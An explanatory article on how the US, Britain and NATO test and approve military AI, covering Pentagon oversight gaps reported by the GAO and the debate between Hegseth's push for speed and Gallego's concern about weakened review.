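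In his memorandum, Trump calls on agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI rigorously and adopt only systems designed to be reliable, robust and controllable. He defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". No test programme can establish that a system is robust in this literal sense. Trump also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, though they may never publish them.

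A week later, US Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if its revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). His six questions cover friendly fire, harm to civilians, enemy manipulation and what the Pentagon tells its allies. He asked for answers by 26 June.

### British and NATO rules

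Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it would apply to an unarmed reconnaissance vehicle that uses AI. The directive implements five ethical principles, one of which requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. British defence standards separately require safety cases for equipment.

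NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They require AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within those uses, in wording very close to the Pentagon's AI principles. They do not create an approval procedure. Of the three documents, JSP 936 has the widest scope, while Directive 3000.09 is clearer about who must approve an autonomous weapon. None of them specifies how much evidence is enough, and the states negotiating in Geneva have not agreed on a figure either.

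### How American projects follow the rules

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, cites 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February. The GAO surveyed an official involved in each of ten projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

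Ten projects are too few to represent 378, some were at an early stage, and several were not robots. A careful team should also be finding risks. The answers about monitoring are more worrying because an assurance case can become invalid after deployment without anyone noticing. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules.

The Pentagon also has few people to help these teams. By February, its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The council where components discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the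 staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

Hegseth had already ordered the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff by about half in May 2025, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the change would remove duplicated work. The armed services run most trials, so the cut does not necessarily make the trials worse. But under Directive 3000.09, the office judges whether the weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, and it now has fewer people to challenge a weak assurance case.

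The GAO expects that better testing will also make acquisition faster. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* summarises another GAO report, which recommends that the Pentagon copy leading companies by involving testers early, testing repeatedly with digital models and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

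### Faster approvals and a new command

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a memo of 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Legal reviews continue. Recording the harm from delay is sensible, but officials who see only that record will tend to approve requests, and Vincent mentions no matching duty to record harm from equipment that officials approved too soon.

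Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists earlier deadlines, which include sending guidance to the forces, creating careers in robotics, consulting Congress about new powers and nominating a commander. None concerns testing, but the memo is only one page long and a fuller plan may cover it.

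### Delay as a risk, and haste as a risk

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that drones already threaten American forces. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable. He said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In his counter-drone memo, he wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. On this view, an official who delays equipment out of caution also creates a risk for the soldiers who go without it.

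Gallego argues that weaker review would shift risk to American troops, allied forces and civilians. He adds that the United States could lose access to an ally's bases or airspace after one serious accident, so an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause one. Military Times cites Owen Daniels, a Georgetown University analyst, who says that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations, can imagine AI choosing targets, but only with confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

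The two sides could agree on a rough calculation and still reach opposite answers. Suppose a robot would replace patrols that lose d soldiers a month, and further trials would take T months. Let p be the chance that the robot has a fault the trials would find, and H the number of deaths the fault would otherwise cause. Counting every life equally, the trials are worth the delay if

pH > dT

If two soldiers die each month for lack of the robot and the trials take three months, waiting for the trials means six deaths. If there is a 10% chance that the robot has a fault that would kill 30 people, fielding it now means three deaths from the fault on average, so the army should field it now. If the chance is 30%, the average is nine deaths, and the army should wait.

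Nobody knows p for a learning-based robot in new conditions. Hegseth's position is easier to defend if p is low, and Gallego's if p is high. An enemy who searches for the fault raises the expected harm, and the fault may kill villagers instead of soldiers.

An army can reduce H without waiting by first using the robot only where few people live, then widening its permitted uses as evidence accumulates. It can also make an urgent approval expire after, for example, 90 days unless the missing trials have taken place. Directive 3000.09 sets no such time limit on its waivers.
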